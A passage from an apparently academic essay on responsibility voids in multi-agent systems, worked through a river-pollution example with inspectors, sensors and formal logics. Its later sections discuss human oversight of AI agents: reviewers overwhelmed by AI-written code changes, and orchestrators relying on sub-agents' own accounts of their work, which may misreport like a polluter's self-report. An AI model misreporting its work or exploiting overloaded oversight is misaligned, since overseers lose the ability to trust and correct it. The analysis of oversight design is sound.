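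## Adding a supervisor

A river authority can add a supervisor without changing the factories. Suppose factories A and B discharge through one outfall, and the authority stations an inspector there who acts last. The inspector sees whether each has dumped, then leaves the outfall open or closes it. Each factory still has 20 kg, so the fish die if at least one factory dumps and the outfall stays open.

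| Factories' choices | Outfall | Fish | Counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | open or closed | live | nobody |
| (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1) | closed | live | inspector |
| (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1) | open | die | inspector |

The inspector can always save the fish by closing the outfall, so the system passes the one-sided check. Neither factory can guarantee that the fish live, because the other may dump and the inspector may do nothing. The inspector is therefore the only agent responsible for any of the bad outcomes.

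Adding an inspector removes the responsibility void even if the inspector has to choose first, because closing the outfall in advance would save the fish just as surely. But an inspector who acts last can allow more waste to be dumped safely. If each factory has 10 kg, that inspector can let a single load through and close the outfall only when both factories dump. An inspector who chooses first can guarantee the fish's survival only by keeping the outfall shut every day.

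With 10 kg each, the inspector is no longer the only responsible agent. Either factory can save the fish by holding back, and the inspector can't take that power away, because closing the outfall never hurts the fish. If both factories dump and the outfall stays open, all three agents are responsible. If the inspector could also order the factories to dump, a factory that wanted to hold back could no longer rely on doing so, and only the inspector would be responsible. Giving a supervisor the power to force the harm as well as veto it can therefore remove responsibility from the other agents.

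The repair also frees polluters from responsibility. Under Naumov's broader definition, which counts agents whose actions made the harm unavoidable, A was responsible on the original river when only A dumped. With an inspector downstream, A's dumping no longer makes the deaths unavoidable, but leaving the outfall open does, so A is not responsible even under this definition. An authority that wants to hold the polluter responsible needs fines or duties as well as an inspector.

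### What a veto cannot do

In the launch procedure for Minuteman II missiles, the President and the two officers each have a veto. As Naumov and Tao explain, the officers' keys are 12 feet apart so that one person can't turn both. All three are responsible for a launch, but nobody is responsible for a failure to launch.

These voids matter if the country is under nuclear attack and failing to retaliate is the bad outcome. A President who refuses to authorise the launch could not have guaranteed it, because an officer might still have refused to turn a key. If the President authorises it, neither officer can guarantee the launch, since neither can make the other turn a key.

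Two agents can't both have the power to force opposite results at the same point, because if both used it, both results would have to happen. So if one agent can veto an action, no other agent can force that action at that point. If a second agent can also veto it, the first can't force it either.

The same thing happens on the river if the bad outcome is waste left on site. Suppose only A has waste, a harmless 10 kg load, and A's tank will overflow unless the load leaves today. If A sends the load and the inspector closes the outfall, the inspector is responsible for the overflow. If A never sends it, nobody is responsible, because A could not be sure the outfall would stay open. The authority can remove this void by allowing the inspector to close the outfall only when more than 15 kg is on its way. A could then guarantee disposal, so A would be responsible if the tank overflowed.

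### Elected dictatorships

A system passes the two-sided check when every result, good or bad, has a responsible agent. Naumov and Tao prove that if there are two possible results, Yes and No, and agents see all earlier steps, a system passes exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. This means that every path contains a point at which one agent, the *dictator* there, can force either result. Their model is a tree of finite depth in which several agents may choose simultaneously at the same point.

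For the easy direction, suppose a path goes through a point with a dictator. The dictator could have forced the opposite outcome, and so is responsible. For the other direction, suppose a system has no voids, but one of its paths has no dictator at any point.

1. Somebody is responsible at the end of that path, so at some point along it an agent could force a result. Take the first point at which any agent could force anything. Call the agent P, and suppose the result it could force is No.
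2. P is not a dictator there, so P cannot force Yes.
3. Let P take an action that keeps No guaranteed. At least one of the points that can follow must be one from which P still cannot force Yes. Otherwise the action would itself have been a way to force Yes. Move to that point and repeat until the process ends, which it does in No.
4. During this stretch P could always force No, so nobody else could force Yes. P couldn't either, because of how step 3 chose the points.
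5. Before this stretch, nobody could force anything. So nobody on the whole path could have forced Yes, and nobody is responsible for the No at its end. This contradicts the assumption that the system has no voids.

In the missile procedure, P is the President, who at the start can force "no launch" but not "launch". Applying the argument here directly gives the void in which the President refuses.

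In Naumov and Tao's example of a system that passes, a dean can approve a proposal, reject it, or send it to a committee of three that decides by majority on paper ballots. No committee member is ever responsible, because no single vote guarantees a majority. The dean is responsible for all four possible outcomes, including the two that the committee decides, because the dean could have forced either result at the start. Under this definition, administrators remain responsible for unpopular decisions they delegate.

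In the two-member Senate, the Vice President is the dictator but decides only after a tie, so no one is responsible for the result of a unanimous vote, whichever way it goes. Letting the Vice President overrule unanimous votes would close both gaps, but it would also make the senators' votes merely advisory.

An elected dictator may change every day, as with the two factories that call heads or tails each day for the only key to both outlets. When each factory has 20 kg, whoever wins the key can kill the fish or spare them, but neither factory can force either outcome before the call.

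The river with an inspector fails the two-sided check. If both factories hold back, the fish live and nobody is responsible for that, since no factory could have killed them against the inspector's will. For the river to pass, the authority would have to give somebody the power to kill the fish even after both factories had held back. That would be absurd, which is a good reason to use the one-sided check when one outcome is plainly bad.

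The theorem no longer holds with three results, since an agent may then be able to prevent any one of them without being able to force any. A river authority could use this to avoid having a dictator. Suppose a load of waste can go to the river, to a tank further away, or to a landfill further still. The inspector approves two of the sites, and at the same time the factory asks for the nearer or the farther of whichever two are approved. The inspector can rule out any one site and so is responsible wherever the waste ends up, but neither the inspector nor the factory can choose the site alone.

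### Definitions that share the responsibility

Naumov and Tao conclude that anyone who wants a system without voids or dictators needs to consider other forms of responsibility. Two other definitions show what difference the form of responsibility can make.

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold a person responsible for a *feature* of an outcome under two conditions. The person's action must have contributed to the feature, meaning it was a necessary part of some set of actual choices that was enough to produce the feature. The person must also have had an option that was less likely to contribute.

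Different people can be responsible for different features of the same outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. In their example, a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in Ben's favour. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. Alice's supporter is responsible for the job going to a social choice theorist, but not for its going to a man. Charlie's supporter is responsible for its going to a man, but not for its going to a social choice theorist, and only the chair is responsible for every feature.

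Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure with at least three possible outcomes, no voids and no fragmentation must have a dictator. This dictator is stronger than an elected one because it can force any outcome from the start. Naumov and Tao describe the result as being about committees that vote on separate criteria, but the proof covers any finite game. The proof assumes that the strategy most likely to contribute to a result is also the best one for avoiding a contribution to its opposite. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than either voids or a dictator.

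Naumov and Tao also compare their definition with one based on best effort, under which a person is responsible for an outcome if another choice would have been better for avoiding it. The exact conditions for a void-free committee under this definition do not involve dictators. In a simple majority vote, for example, everyone who voted for a bill could have done more to stop it by voting against it, so a bill that passes always has responsible supporters, even if it passes unanimously.

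The definitions disagree about the river, too. The table assumes that each factory has 20 kg, only A dumps, and the fish die.

| An agent is responsible if it … | No inspector | Inspector leaves the outfall open |
|---|---|---|
| could have guaranteed that the fish live | nobody | inspector |
| could have guaranteed it, or made the deaths unavoidable | A | inspector |
| contributed and had an option less likely to contribute | A | A and inspector |
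| had a better option for avoiding the deaths | A | A and inspector |

The last two definitions keep the polluter responsible after the inspector arrives, which most people would probably want. But under these definitions some agent is already responsible in the original river, even though no single agent could have protected the fish, so they give a designer no reason to add the inspector. It seems sensible to use the first definition to decide whether the river needs an inspector, and one of the others to decide whom to blame.

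Under Braham and van Hees's definition, A's responsibility also depends on what A expected. If A was certain that the inspector would close the outfall, A saw no risk that dumping would contribute to the deaths, so A is not responsible. If the inspector was equally certain that the factories never dump, and had stopped looking, nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees use the term "epistemic void" for a void that arises from such justified but false beliefs. They had earlier argued that committee designers need not worry about epistemic voids, but they concede that the argument is not very convincing in other settings.

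### The price of concentrated power

Braham and van Hees give reasons against simply appointing a dictator. A single decision-maker loses the knowledge and representation that wider participation brings, and leaves other people little chance to take responsibility. Much of social life also consists of separate decisions that nobody could centralise. Yet Naumov and Tao's theorem about diffusion shows that agents who decide in turn also need a dictator to avoid sharing responsibility.

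An inspector who can only close an outfall has much less power than a dean. A greater worry is that everyone will come to depend on the inspector. Suppose each of the two factories independently dumps on 10% of days. Without an inspector, the fish die on 19% of days. An inspector who misses one day of dumping in five reduces this to 3.8%, if the factories behave as before. But if both factories leave preventing pollution to the inspector and dump every day, the fish die on 20% of days, slightly more than with no inspector.

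A second inspector with a separate valve would help, as in Mohsen and Naumov's peer oversight. If the two inspectors err independently, both miss the same discharge only 4% of the time. But their errors may not be independent, since each may leave the checking to the other. A second valve also causes more needless closures. If each inspector wrongly closes a valve on 5% of days, waste that could safely be discharged stays on site on almost 10% of days.

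Rotating the inspector's job spreads the power without adding vetoes. The void check requires only that somebody on each path to harm can prevent it, so the authority can appoint a different inspector every week or choose one by lot from the factories' neighbours.

### Blame without control

All these results assume that supervisors have the power shown in the model. If they don't, they may become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little real control over. A designer can cause this by adding "inspector: close" to the model without asking whether the inspector has time to do it.

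Suppose one inspector looks after five rivers like this one and can close only two outfalls a day. As with the three lakes, the result of the void check depends on how the designer defines the harm. If the harm is dead fish in one particular river, the inspector could have prevented it by closing that river's outfall, so each river passes the check and the inspector is responsible wherever fish die. On a day when the factories pollute all five rivers, the inspector closes two outfalls and is responsible for the other three rivers, although no choice could have saved more than two. If the harm is instead dead fish in *any* river, there is a void whenever the factories pollute three or more.

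Checking each river separately is more tempting, since each has its own file with the inspector's name on it. A designer who gives one supervisor several tasks should therefore also check for the combined harm.

### Reviewers who cannot keep up

*The Responsibility Vacuum* describes a similar overload in software companies. AI agents write changes to a program, automated tests check them, and a person must approve each change before it takes effect. The "vacuum" arises when nobody with the authority to approve a change can work out in the time available what it does and how it might fail.

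The argument rests on five assumptions:

- Agents can produce decisions faster than any fixed human capacity to check them.
- Every decision needs a person's formal approval.
- Nobody is responsible for whole batches of decisions.
- The organisation values speed over careful checking.
- Authority attaches to each decision separately.

Part of the paper's conclusion follows from its assumptions. If a reviewer can understand 50 changes a day and approves 500, nobody has understood at least 450 of them. But the reviewer might still check 50 properly, or reject the other 450, though the fourth assumption makes rejection unlikely. The paper also makes a stronger claim about how people behave, that above some threshold careful review gives way entirely to ritual, but it gives no data to support this. It also gives no data for its claim that more automated tests make matters worse because reviewers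 look at the test results and stop reading the code. That may well happen, but good tests could also save reviewers time by catching simple errors.

The overloaded reviewer passes the void check because the reviewer knows that rejecting everything would keep out every bad change, and is therefore counterfactually responsible for each one that gets through. Overload becomes a problem only when the system also has to let useful changes through. A designer who wants the check to detect overload should also count a long queue of useful changes as a harm.

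The paper's three possible responses all have a counterpart on the five rivers.

1. *Slow down.* The authority allows discharges into at most two rivers a day. The inspector can then always close enough outfalls, so the combined check passes. The cost is that less waste leaves.
2. *Make somebody responsible for the whole.* The authority appoints a manager for all five rivers. This closes the void only if the manager gets a matching power, such as a switch that shuts every outfall at once. A new job title alone changes nothing in the model.
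3. *Accept that the system runs itself.* Sensors operate the gates, and the authority pays for any damage. The paper acknowledges that this leaves the vacuum in place and only settles who is liable.

The first two are repairs in the sense used here, as long as enough waste can still leave. The third resembles a fine, because it makes somebody pay for the dead fish without giving anyone the power to save them.

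### A claimed limit on accountability for AI

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a more sweeping claim. They offer a theorem that no way of assigning responsibility can work once AI agents are autonomous enough and interact with people in a feedback loop. Each way of assigning responsibility divides every type of outcome into shares, which must satisfy four axioms:

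- *Attributability*: only agents who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
- *Foreseeability*: no agent's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what the agent did and knew.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem makes three further assumptions. Each AI agent acts partly on a policy aligned with its human supervisor's and partly on its own. An agent has a causal effect on an outcome exactly when it can foresee that outcome to some degree. Every feedback loop settles into a single equilibrium. An AI agent's autonomy is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's.

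Let *n* be the number of agents in the smallest loop that contains both people and AI, and let *L* be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in that loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the loop produces some type of outcome that only its members affect, so only they can have shares of the responsibility for it. They also argue that no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − *L*, which limits each share to 1 − *L*. The shares then add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*), which is less than 1 if *L* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. With three agents, the threshold is two thirds. At *L* = 0.7, each of the three can have a share of at most 0.3, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

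The final arithmetic is correct, but the cap of 1 − *L* is not. It wrongly implies that an outcome must be improbable if it depends on unpredictable agents. Suppose there are only two types of outcome, "the fish die" and "the fish live". If only members of the loop affect whether the fish die, then only they affect whether the fish live, so the cap applies to both. At *L* = 0.7, an agent would have to give each a probability of at most 0.3, although the two probabilities must add up to 1. The same contradiction arises whenever *L* is above one half, which includes every case in which the theorem would apply. The appendix derives a looser bound that includes the outcome's ordinary probability, which the theorem's cap omits.

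The axioms also conflict without any AI. Suppose a factory knowingly uses an old pipe with a 10% chance of leaking, and the pipe leaks. Foreseeability limits the factory's share of responsibility to 0.1, while completeness requires it to be 1, because nobody else was involved. This system has no feedback loop and allows no legitimate assignment, although Tibebu and Shemtaga say that systems without loops always allow one. The threshold therefore does not separate systems that people can govern from those they can't.

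Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems and found unassigned responsibility in exactly the cases that the theorem predicts. They calculated the unassigned part with the theorem's own formula, so the results could hardly have been different, and they present the tests as a check of internal consistency. Their claim that more transparency cannot help at a fixed level of autonomy has a similar weakness. They define autonomy so that transparency lowers it whenever it helps a supervisor share an agent's beliefs, so holding autonomy fixed rules out this benefit by definition.

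Even a correct theorem of this kind would not establish a responsibility void, because counterfactual responsibility is not divided into shares that add up to 1. All three people in the missile procedure are responsible for a launch, and none of them is less responsible because of the other two. If programs ran both factories and nobody could predict what they would do, the inspector could still keep the fish alive by closing the outfall. But an inspector who had to set the outfall before the programs acted would find it harder to tell when the river could safely take a load. The inspector would therefore keep the outfall shut more often, and more waste would stay on site.

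## Adding observation and communication

The inspector at the outfall needed no information to keep the fish alive, because closing the gate was always safe. In many systems, however, a supervisor who intervenes at the wrong time does harm, so the supervisor needs information as well as power. A responsibility void can arise only because the agent with the power does not know when to use it.

### Having the right move without knowing it

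Naumov and Tao show a problem with the plain definition of counterfactual responsibility using a draw of straws, like the one that decided a tied vote for a county council seat in Northumberland, England, in 2017. Alice holds a long and a short straw so that Bob cannot see which is which, and Bob pulls the left or the right one. However Alice has arranged them, one of the two pulls would give Bob the straw he wants. By the plain definition, Bob is therefore responsible if he pulls the other one, even though he had no way of knowing which to choose.

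To avoid this result, the model has to specify which states each agent can tell apart. Bob cannot tell whether the long straw is on the left or the right. A *uniform strategy* picks the same action in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. "Pull whichever straw is long" is not uniform, so Bob cannot follow it. An agent is *epistemically responsible* for an outcome if at some point it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome and knew which strategy that was.

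Knowing the strategy means that a single uniform strategy works from every state the agent considers possible. Bob has no such strategy, because no single pull wins in both cases. He would still be blamed under weaker conditions, because "always pull the right straw" is a uniform strategy that wins whenever the right straw is the good one, and he knows that *some* pull wins.

Ignorance does not always excuse an agent, because some actions are safe in every case. Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe four community leaders who can each drop a pill into a king's wine. N's pill contains 1 gram of poison and E's contains 3, while W's contains 3 grams of antidote and S's contains 5. Each gram of antidote neutralises a gram of poison, but 4 grams of either left over will kill the king. N and E act first, and W and S do not see what they do. If all four drop their pills, 4 grams of antidote remain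 and the king dies. W and S could have saved him by agreeing that only W would drop a pill, which works whether the cup holds 0, 1, 3 or 4 grams of poison. They are therefore responsible as a group, even though they did not know what was in the cup.

An agent also has no excuse if it could have found out. If looking at a gauge is one of the inspector's actions, "look, then decide" is a strategy the inspector knows, so an inspector who never looks is epistemically responsible for the result.

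Naumov and Tao again work backwards from the end to find the points from which an agent knows how to force a result. They now add a point if a single action leads into the set both from that point and from every other point the agent confuses with it. They also add a point if *all* of the agent's actions there lead into the set, since any choice then works. This second rule matters for agents who lose information, such as jurors whom a judge has told to disregard some evidence. Such an agent may know in advance that it will reach a point where it cannot tell which point it is at, but where any action will work.

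### One bit at the outfall

Suppose the shared outfall also carries the factories' cooling water. A factory has to halt production before it can dump its 20 kg, and a halted factory releases no cooling water. When the gate is closed, the basin behind it can hold the flow if at least one factory has halted, but it overflows and floods a village if both are running. The inspector operates the gate from an office in town and acts last.

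| Factories' choices | Gate open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | no harm | flood |
| (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1) | dead fish | no harm |

If both floods and dead fish count as harm, four of the eight possible runs are bad. The system passes the plain void check because the inspector can always prevent harm by closing the gate if somebody dumped and leaving it open otherwise. But an inspector who cannot see the discharges has no safe choice, because leaving the gate open causes harm if somebody dumped and closing it causes harm if nobody did. Neither factory can guarantee a good outcome, because the outcome also depends on the other factory and the gate. All four bad outcomes are therefore voids under the epistemic definition.

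A signal showing whether anybody has dumped closes all the responsibility gaps. The inspector then knows the safe choice and is responsible for any harm. A flow meter on the shared pipe is enough, because the pipe flows at its full rate only if neither factory has halted. The inspector does not need to know which factory dumped, but an authority that also wants to fine the polluter does.

Other signals that also carry just one bit are less useful:

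| What the inspector learns | Bad outcomes for which nobody is responsible |
|---|---|
| nothing | four |
| whether both factories dumped | three |
| whether A dumped | two |
| whether anybody dumped | none |
| exactly who dumped | none |

If the inspector learns only what A did, closing the gate is safe when A dumped. When A held back, the inspector still doesn't know what B did, so two voids remain. In general, when a single supervisor acts once, after all the other agents, a signal enables the supervisor to prevent the harm if, for each reading, some action is safe in every state that could produce it.

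The signal the inspector needs depends on how much each factory has in stock. With 10 kg at each factory, a sensor at A alone is enough to remove the responsibility void. If A did not dump, at most 10 kg is on its way and the inspector can leave the gate open. If A dumped, A has halted and the inspector can close the gate. But this plan always blocks A's waste. To let a single load through from either factory, the inspector has to know whether *both* dumped.

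A new action can also replace a sensor. If the inspector could pump the whole flow into a reserve tank, whatever it contained, doing so would be safe without any information. However, running the pump every day might cost far more than a flow meter.

### Channels in the logic of action updates

Galimullin and colleagues extended ATL-D, their logic of granting and revoking actions, to cover knowledge. The extension, ATEL-D, adds the formula K_a φ, "agent a knows that φ", and links the states each agent cannot tell apart. An update now names two groups of agents, C and D. The grant [φ : α → C, D]⁺ gives action α to the agents in C wherever φ is true, and lets both groups know whether φ is true by removing all their links between states where φ is true and states where it is false.

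If C is empty, nobody gains an action and the update is purely a channel. With I for the inspector and *dumped* for "somebody has dumped", the flow meter is the following update, where *check* now stands for the epistemic void check:

[dumped : close → ∅, {I}]⁺ *check*

The update changes the whole model, so it represents a meter that the authority installs permanently, as opposed to a single message.

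Granting an agent an action only when φ is true also lets the agent work out whether φ is true, because agents are assumed to always know which actions they have. Revoking an action under a condition has the same effect. Suppose the authority fits the gate with a lock that blocks "close" whenever nobody has dumped. The flood becomes impossible, and the inspector can tell from the lock whether somebody has dumped. The lock still needs a sensor, but the inspector does not need a separate display.

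Galimullin and colleagues illustrate this with the two robots carrying an oxygen tank to Bob's room, one step to the right of the salon. The second robot again starts without the action "right", and now neither robot is sure where it is. The first detects only Wi-Fi strength, which is high in Bob's room, so it cannot tell the salon from the balcony. The second detects only temperature, so it cannot tell the salon from Bob's room. The designer wants the robots to be able to reach Bob in one step.

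- *Grant "right" to the second robot everywhere.* This fails, because the condition is always true and so tells the robots nothing.
- *Grant it everywhere except in Bob's room.* The second robot learns that it is in the salon. The first still does not know whether to go right, as it should from the salon, or left, as it should from the balcony.
- *Grant it only where the robots are neither in Bob's room nor in the warm, and inform the first robot too.* Only the salon meets this condition, so both robots know where they are and both go right.

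Before the last update, each robot knows that the update would help. Galimullin and colleagues suggest that robots could use knowledge like this to ask an administrator for the change they need.

A designer who uses ATEL-D for a void check should take care with three details, the first of which is the meaning of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩. In ATL-D, a strategy only has to work from the actual state. Under that rule, Bob counts as able to win the draw. The robot example and epistemic responsibility both require a stricter reading, in which the strategy works from every state that the agents consider possible.

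The outer part of the formula also has to change. In the original check, ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ meant "there is a possible path". With uniform strategies, it misses paths on which an agent acts differently at two points that it cannot tell apart. The check ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(¬helpless R ¬bad) covers every path, because the empty group has no strategy to restrict. This formula means that, on every path, any bad state comes after a state in which somebody could knowingly have ruled out the harm.

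A conditional grant also tells the agent whether the condition holds, without a separate sensor. In ATEL-D, the agents learn this even if they already had the action, or if a revocation fails because it would have left them with no actions. The designer has to make sure the real system provides this information too.

Adding a channel cannot by itself create a responsibility void in this model. An informed agent can distinguish more states, so it has at least as many uniform strategies as before. The other agents' guarantees still hold, because they already had to hold against anything that agent might do, with or without the information.

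Knowledge makes the check harder to compute. When agents see everything, a program can work backwards and choose the best action in each state separately, which takes polynomial time. With uniform strategies, an agent must choose the same action in every state that looks the same to it, so the program has to find a whole strategy at once. Galimullin and colleagues proved that evaluating ATEL-D formulas is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, which means a program could do it in polynomial time if it could call a solver for NP problems. Evaluation is Δ₂ᵖ-complete even without updates, so the added difficulty comes from the agents' uncertainty.

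### Dictators with incomplete information

When agents see everything and there are two possible results, a system passes the two-sided check exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. With incomplete information, Naumov and Tao found no such exact match. They distinguish two kinds of dictator:

- An *epistemic dictator* knows how to force either result.
- A *semi-epistemic dictator* knows how to force one result and also has a strategy that would force the other, but may not know which strategy that is.

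If every path has an epistemic dictator at some point, every result has an epistemically responsible agent. That in turn implies that every path has a semi-epistemic dictator at some point. Neither converse holds, so the void-free systems include every elected epistemic dictatorship and some other systems, but not every elected semi-epistemic dictatorship.

One of Naumov and Tao's counterexamples is a void-free system in which some paths have no epistemic dictator. At one point, agent B has an action that leads directly to Yes. But B cannot tell this point from another, where every action leads to No, so B does not know how to force Yes. Because B does know how to force No, B is responsible if the result is Yes, even though B could not have been sure of getting Yes. Every other result also has a responsible agent.

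The other counterexample modifies the straw draw by letting Bob concede the seat to Alice. Bob now knows how to lose, and one of the two pulls would make him win, so he is a semi-epistemic dictator. He is responsible if he wins, because he could have conceded, but nobody is responsible if he loses, because nobody knew how to make him win.

The inspector illustrates the same range:

| Inspector | Preventing harm | Causing harm | One-sided check | Two-sided check |
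|---|---|---|---|---|
| no signal | possible, but does not know how | possible, but does not know how | fails | fails |
| no signal, but a pump to the reserve tank | knows how | possible, but does not know how | passes | fails |
| flow meter | knows how | knows how | passes | passes |

With the pump, the inspector is in the same position as Bob when Bob can concede. Somebody is responsible for every flood and every dead fish, but nobody is responsible for a day without harm, since nobody knew how to cause harm that day. An authority that cares only about harm can accept this. The flow meter makes the inspector a full epistemic dictator, who can knowingly prevent harm or cause it.

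The proof shows why the weaker kind of dictator appears. It follows the argument for full information, starting from the first point where some agent knows how to force a result, say No. If that agent had no strategy at all for Yes, the process could continue to a No for which nobody was responsible. In a void-free system, the agent must therefore have a strategy for Yes, but the argument does not require the agent to know that strategy.

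### Choosing the fewest sensors and messages

Galimullin and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a suitable update in ATEL-D. Engineers have studied similar problems for decades without mentioning responsibility, and their results apply to voids if the goal is for a particular supervisor to be able to prevent the harm. Giving a supervisor that ability is enough to close a void but, as with norms, is not always necessary.

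Much of this work concerns *discrete-event systems*, in which events such as "A dumps" move the system from state to state. A supervisor sees some types of event and can block some types. Its task is feasible only if it never has to block an event after one history and allow it after another that looks the same to the supervisor. Uniform strategies express the same restriction. *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems* (Yoo and Lafortune, 2002) proved that finding the smallest set of event types that the supervisor must see is NP-complete.

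The smallest set of sensors is not always the cheapest. *Approximating the Minimal Sensor Selection for Supervisory Control* (Rohloff, Khuller and Kortsarz, 2005) gives an example in which a supervisor can block one type of event, α, and needs to know when to do so. Either a sensor for α or sensors for any two of β, γ and λ are enough. The sensors cost 7 for α, 4 for β, 5 for γ and 2 for λ, so the cheapest choice is β and λ, which cost 6 together. The paper also shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a roughly good approximation in all cases.

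Choosing messages is about as hard. Rohloff and van Schuppen (2005), in *Approximating Minimal Communicated Event Sets for Decentralized Supervisory Control*, ask how few types of event one controller must report to another when each sees and controls part of a system. In their example, one controller sees all four types of event but cannot block any, while the other can block all of them but sees nothing. Reporting two of the four types is enough. The problem is NP-complete and just as hard to approximate, so they propose a greedy method that repeatedly selects the event type on the largest share of the paths to a wrong decision, until no such path remains.

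These papers count one sensor for each type of event, so the river would need two sensors, or ten if there were ten factories. The flow meter needs only two readings in either case. A designer who only picks from a list of existing sensors may therefore miss a better one that combines them.

Another group of papers allows such combinations. They use partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which a single agent acts, chance determines what happens next, and the agent sees only an observation of the current state. In *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) ask which observations an agent needs if it can have only a limited number. In one example, an agent starts at random in a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. With a sensor in every square, it needs 2.25 steps on average. Two sensors give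 the same average if they are in the two squares above the goal, because the agent can go down if it detects a sensor and right otherwise. Putting the two sensors in the middle and right squares of the top row raises the average to 2.75.

What an agent observes can matter more than how much it observes. In another of their examples, an agent stands on a line of five places and has to reach the middle one. Telling it which side of the middle it is on solves the problem. Telling it how far away it is takes the same number of observations but doesn't tell it which way to go.

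*Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu, 2017) shows that memory can also replace sensors. In its example, an agent starts at the left end of a row of three squares and has to grab a treasure in the rightmost one. The agent needs three memory states to carry out "right, right, grab" if all three squares look the same, but only two if the last square looks different. Similarly, if the factories dumped every Monday and on no other day, the inspector could use a calendar instead of a flow meter.

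| What the designer looks for | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| fewest event types that a supervisor must see | NP-complete | Yoo and Lafortune |
| fewest event types that one controller must report to another | NP-complete | Rohloff and van Schuppen |
| few extra observations, so that an agent reaches a goal with probability 1 | NP-complete if memory and observations have a limit, EXPTIME-complete if not | Chatterjee and colleagues |
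| few observations, so that the expected cost stays below a limit | undecidable in general; NP-complete if the agent has no memory and never randomises | Konsta and colleagues |

"Undecidable" means no algorithm solves every case. Fortunately, a void check tests what an agent can guarantee and does not involve expected costs. In a process that ends after a fixed number of steps, reaching a goal with probability 1 is the same as guaranteeing it whatever happens, so the results of Chatterjee and colleagues are the closer match.

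Practical methods are also improving. Chatterjee and colleagues' program could handle models with ten thousand states. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) reports a method for the restricted versions of Konsta and colleagues' problem that is five orders of magnitude faster and handles models three orders of magnitude larger. A river authority with ten possible sensors could simply test all 1,024 combinations.

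### Late, false and useless signals

A signal helps only if it arrives before the decision. If the waste reaches the gate in two hours and the message takes three, the meter doesn't help the inspector. The authority could either speed up the message or add a holding tank that delays the waste by more than an hour. *Minimization of Sensor Activation in Discrete-Event Systems with Control Delays* (2023) addresses systems in which both observations and the supervisor's commands arrive late.

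False readings are harder to fit into a void check. If the meter can err in either direction, however rarely, no reading makes either choice completely safe, and all four voids return. Such a meter can still be very useful. If each factory again dumps independently on 10% of days, an inspector without a meter does best by always leaving the gate open, which leads to harm on 19% of days. A meter that is wrong on 1% of days reduces the harm to 1%. With three such meters that err independently, an inspector who follows the majority reduces it to about 0.03%.

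A check that tests only for guarantees gives the same result for all these systems, so the designer has to decide what error rate is acceptable. In *Selecting Observation Platforms for Optimized Anomaly Detectability under Unreliable Partial Observations*, Lin, Garcia and Yoo look for a combination of unreliable sensors that balances cost against performance.

The direction of the errors matters too. If the meter sometimes misses a discharge but never raises a false alarm, the inspector can still rely on an alarm and is responsible for ignoring one. The voids remain only on days without an alarm. A device that sends a message only when it detects a discharge is likely to err this way, because it sends nothing when it is broken, just as when the river is clean. If it also sent a daily "all clear", the inspector would notice the fault but still would not know what to do with the gate that day.

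The authority also has to consider who sends the message. If the factories report their own discharges, a report is another action, and either factory can lie. The inspector then knows only what they have reported, and the void returns. An independent meter avoids this problem.

Extra information never hurts in the logic, but it can overwhelm people and programs. Ten factories that each report every day can produce 1,024 different combinations of reports. An inspector without time to read every report may in practice be unable to tell a clean day from a dirty one, in which case the model should treat those states as indistinguishable. Combining the reports into a single warning light removes the overload and keeps the information the inspector needs.

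### Supervising AI agents

Systems of AI agents can separate authority from information in the same way. In many of them, an orchestrator program divides a goal into tasks and delegates these to sub-agents, which may delegate further. Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that such systems leave poor evidence of how they reached a decision, because the relevant context is scattered across the agents and their reasoning is inaccessible. Logs record what the agents did but not why they had permission to do it.

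Solozobov rates four types of system on whether they produce six kinds of evidence automatically. Systems that follow fixed rules produce five of the six, and systems of freely delegating AI agents produce none. Solozobov based these ratings on an analysis of how such systems work and did not measure deployed ones. The ratings exclude systems with fixed patterns of delegation and a fixed list of actions, which may avoid some of the problems. Restricting how sub-agents delegate could therefore be a repair in itself.

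An orchestrator that can stop any sub-agent passes the plain void check. But if stopping useful work also counts as harm, the orchestrator, like the inspector with no meter, fails the epistemic check unless it can tell harmful actions from useful ones. It may not need access to the sub-agents' reasoning to do so. If the harm is overspending, a program that compares each payment with the budget provides the required bit before the money is spent. If the harm is a subtle software fault, no such measurement may exist, and the orchestrator may have only the sub-agent's own account of its work, which has the same weakness as a factory's report of its own discharges.

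## Finding the smallest repair and what it costs

Several changes would each close the responsibility void on the river, so the authority has to choose one. Designers often prefer the smallest change. In an example from Galimullin and colleagues, a university whose selection procedure seems unfair would rather adjust it than replace it. Programmers adding a feature likewise prefer not to rewrite most of their program.

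### What to count

The size of a repair depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose every factory has 20 kg of waste and the authority is considering three repairs. It could let only one factory dump, cut the stocks of all factories except A until they total less than 15 kg, or give one factory a plant that treats waste from all the factories. The table gives the size of each repair for two factories on the river and for ten.

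| Repair | Actions granted or revoked | Transitions changed |
|---|---|---|
| only one factory keeps "dump" | 1, then 9 | 2, then 1,022 |
| smaller stocks for all but A | 2, then 18 | 1, then 511 |
| one factory gains "treat" | 1, then 1 | 2, then 512 |

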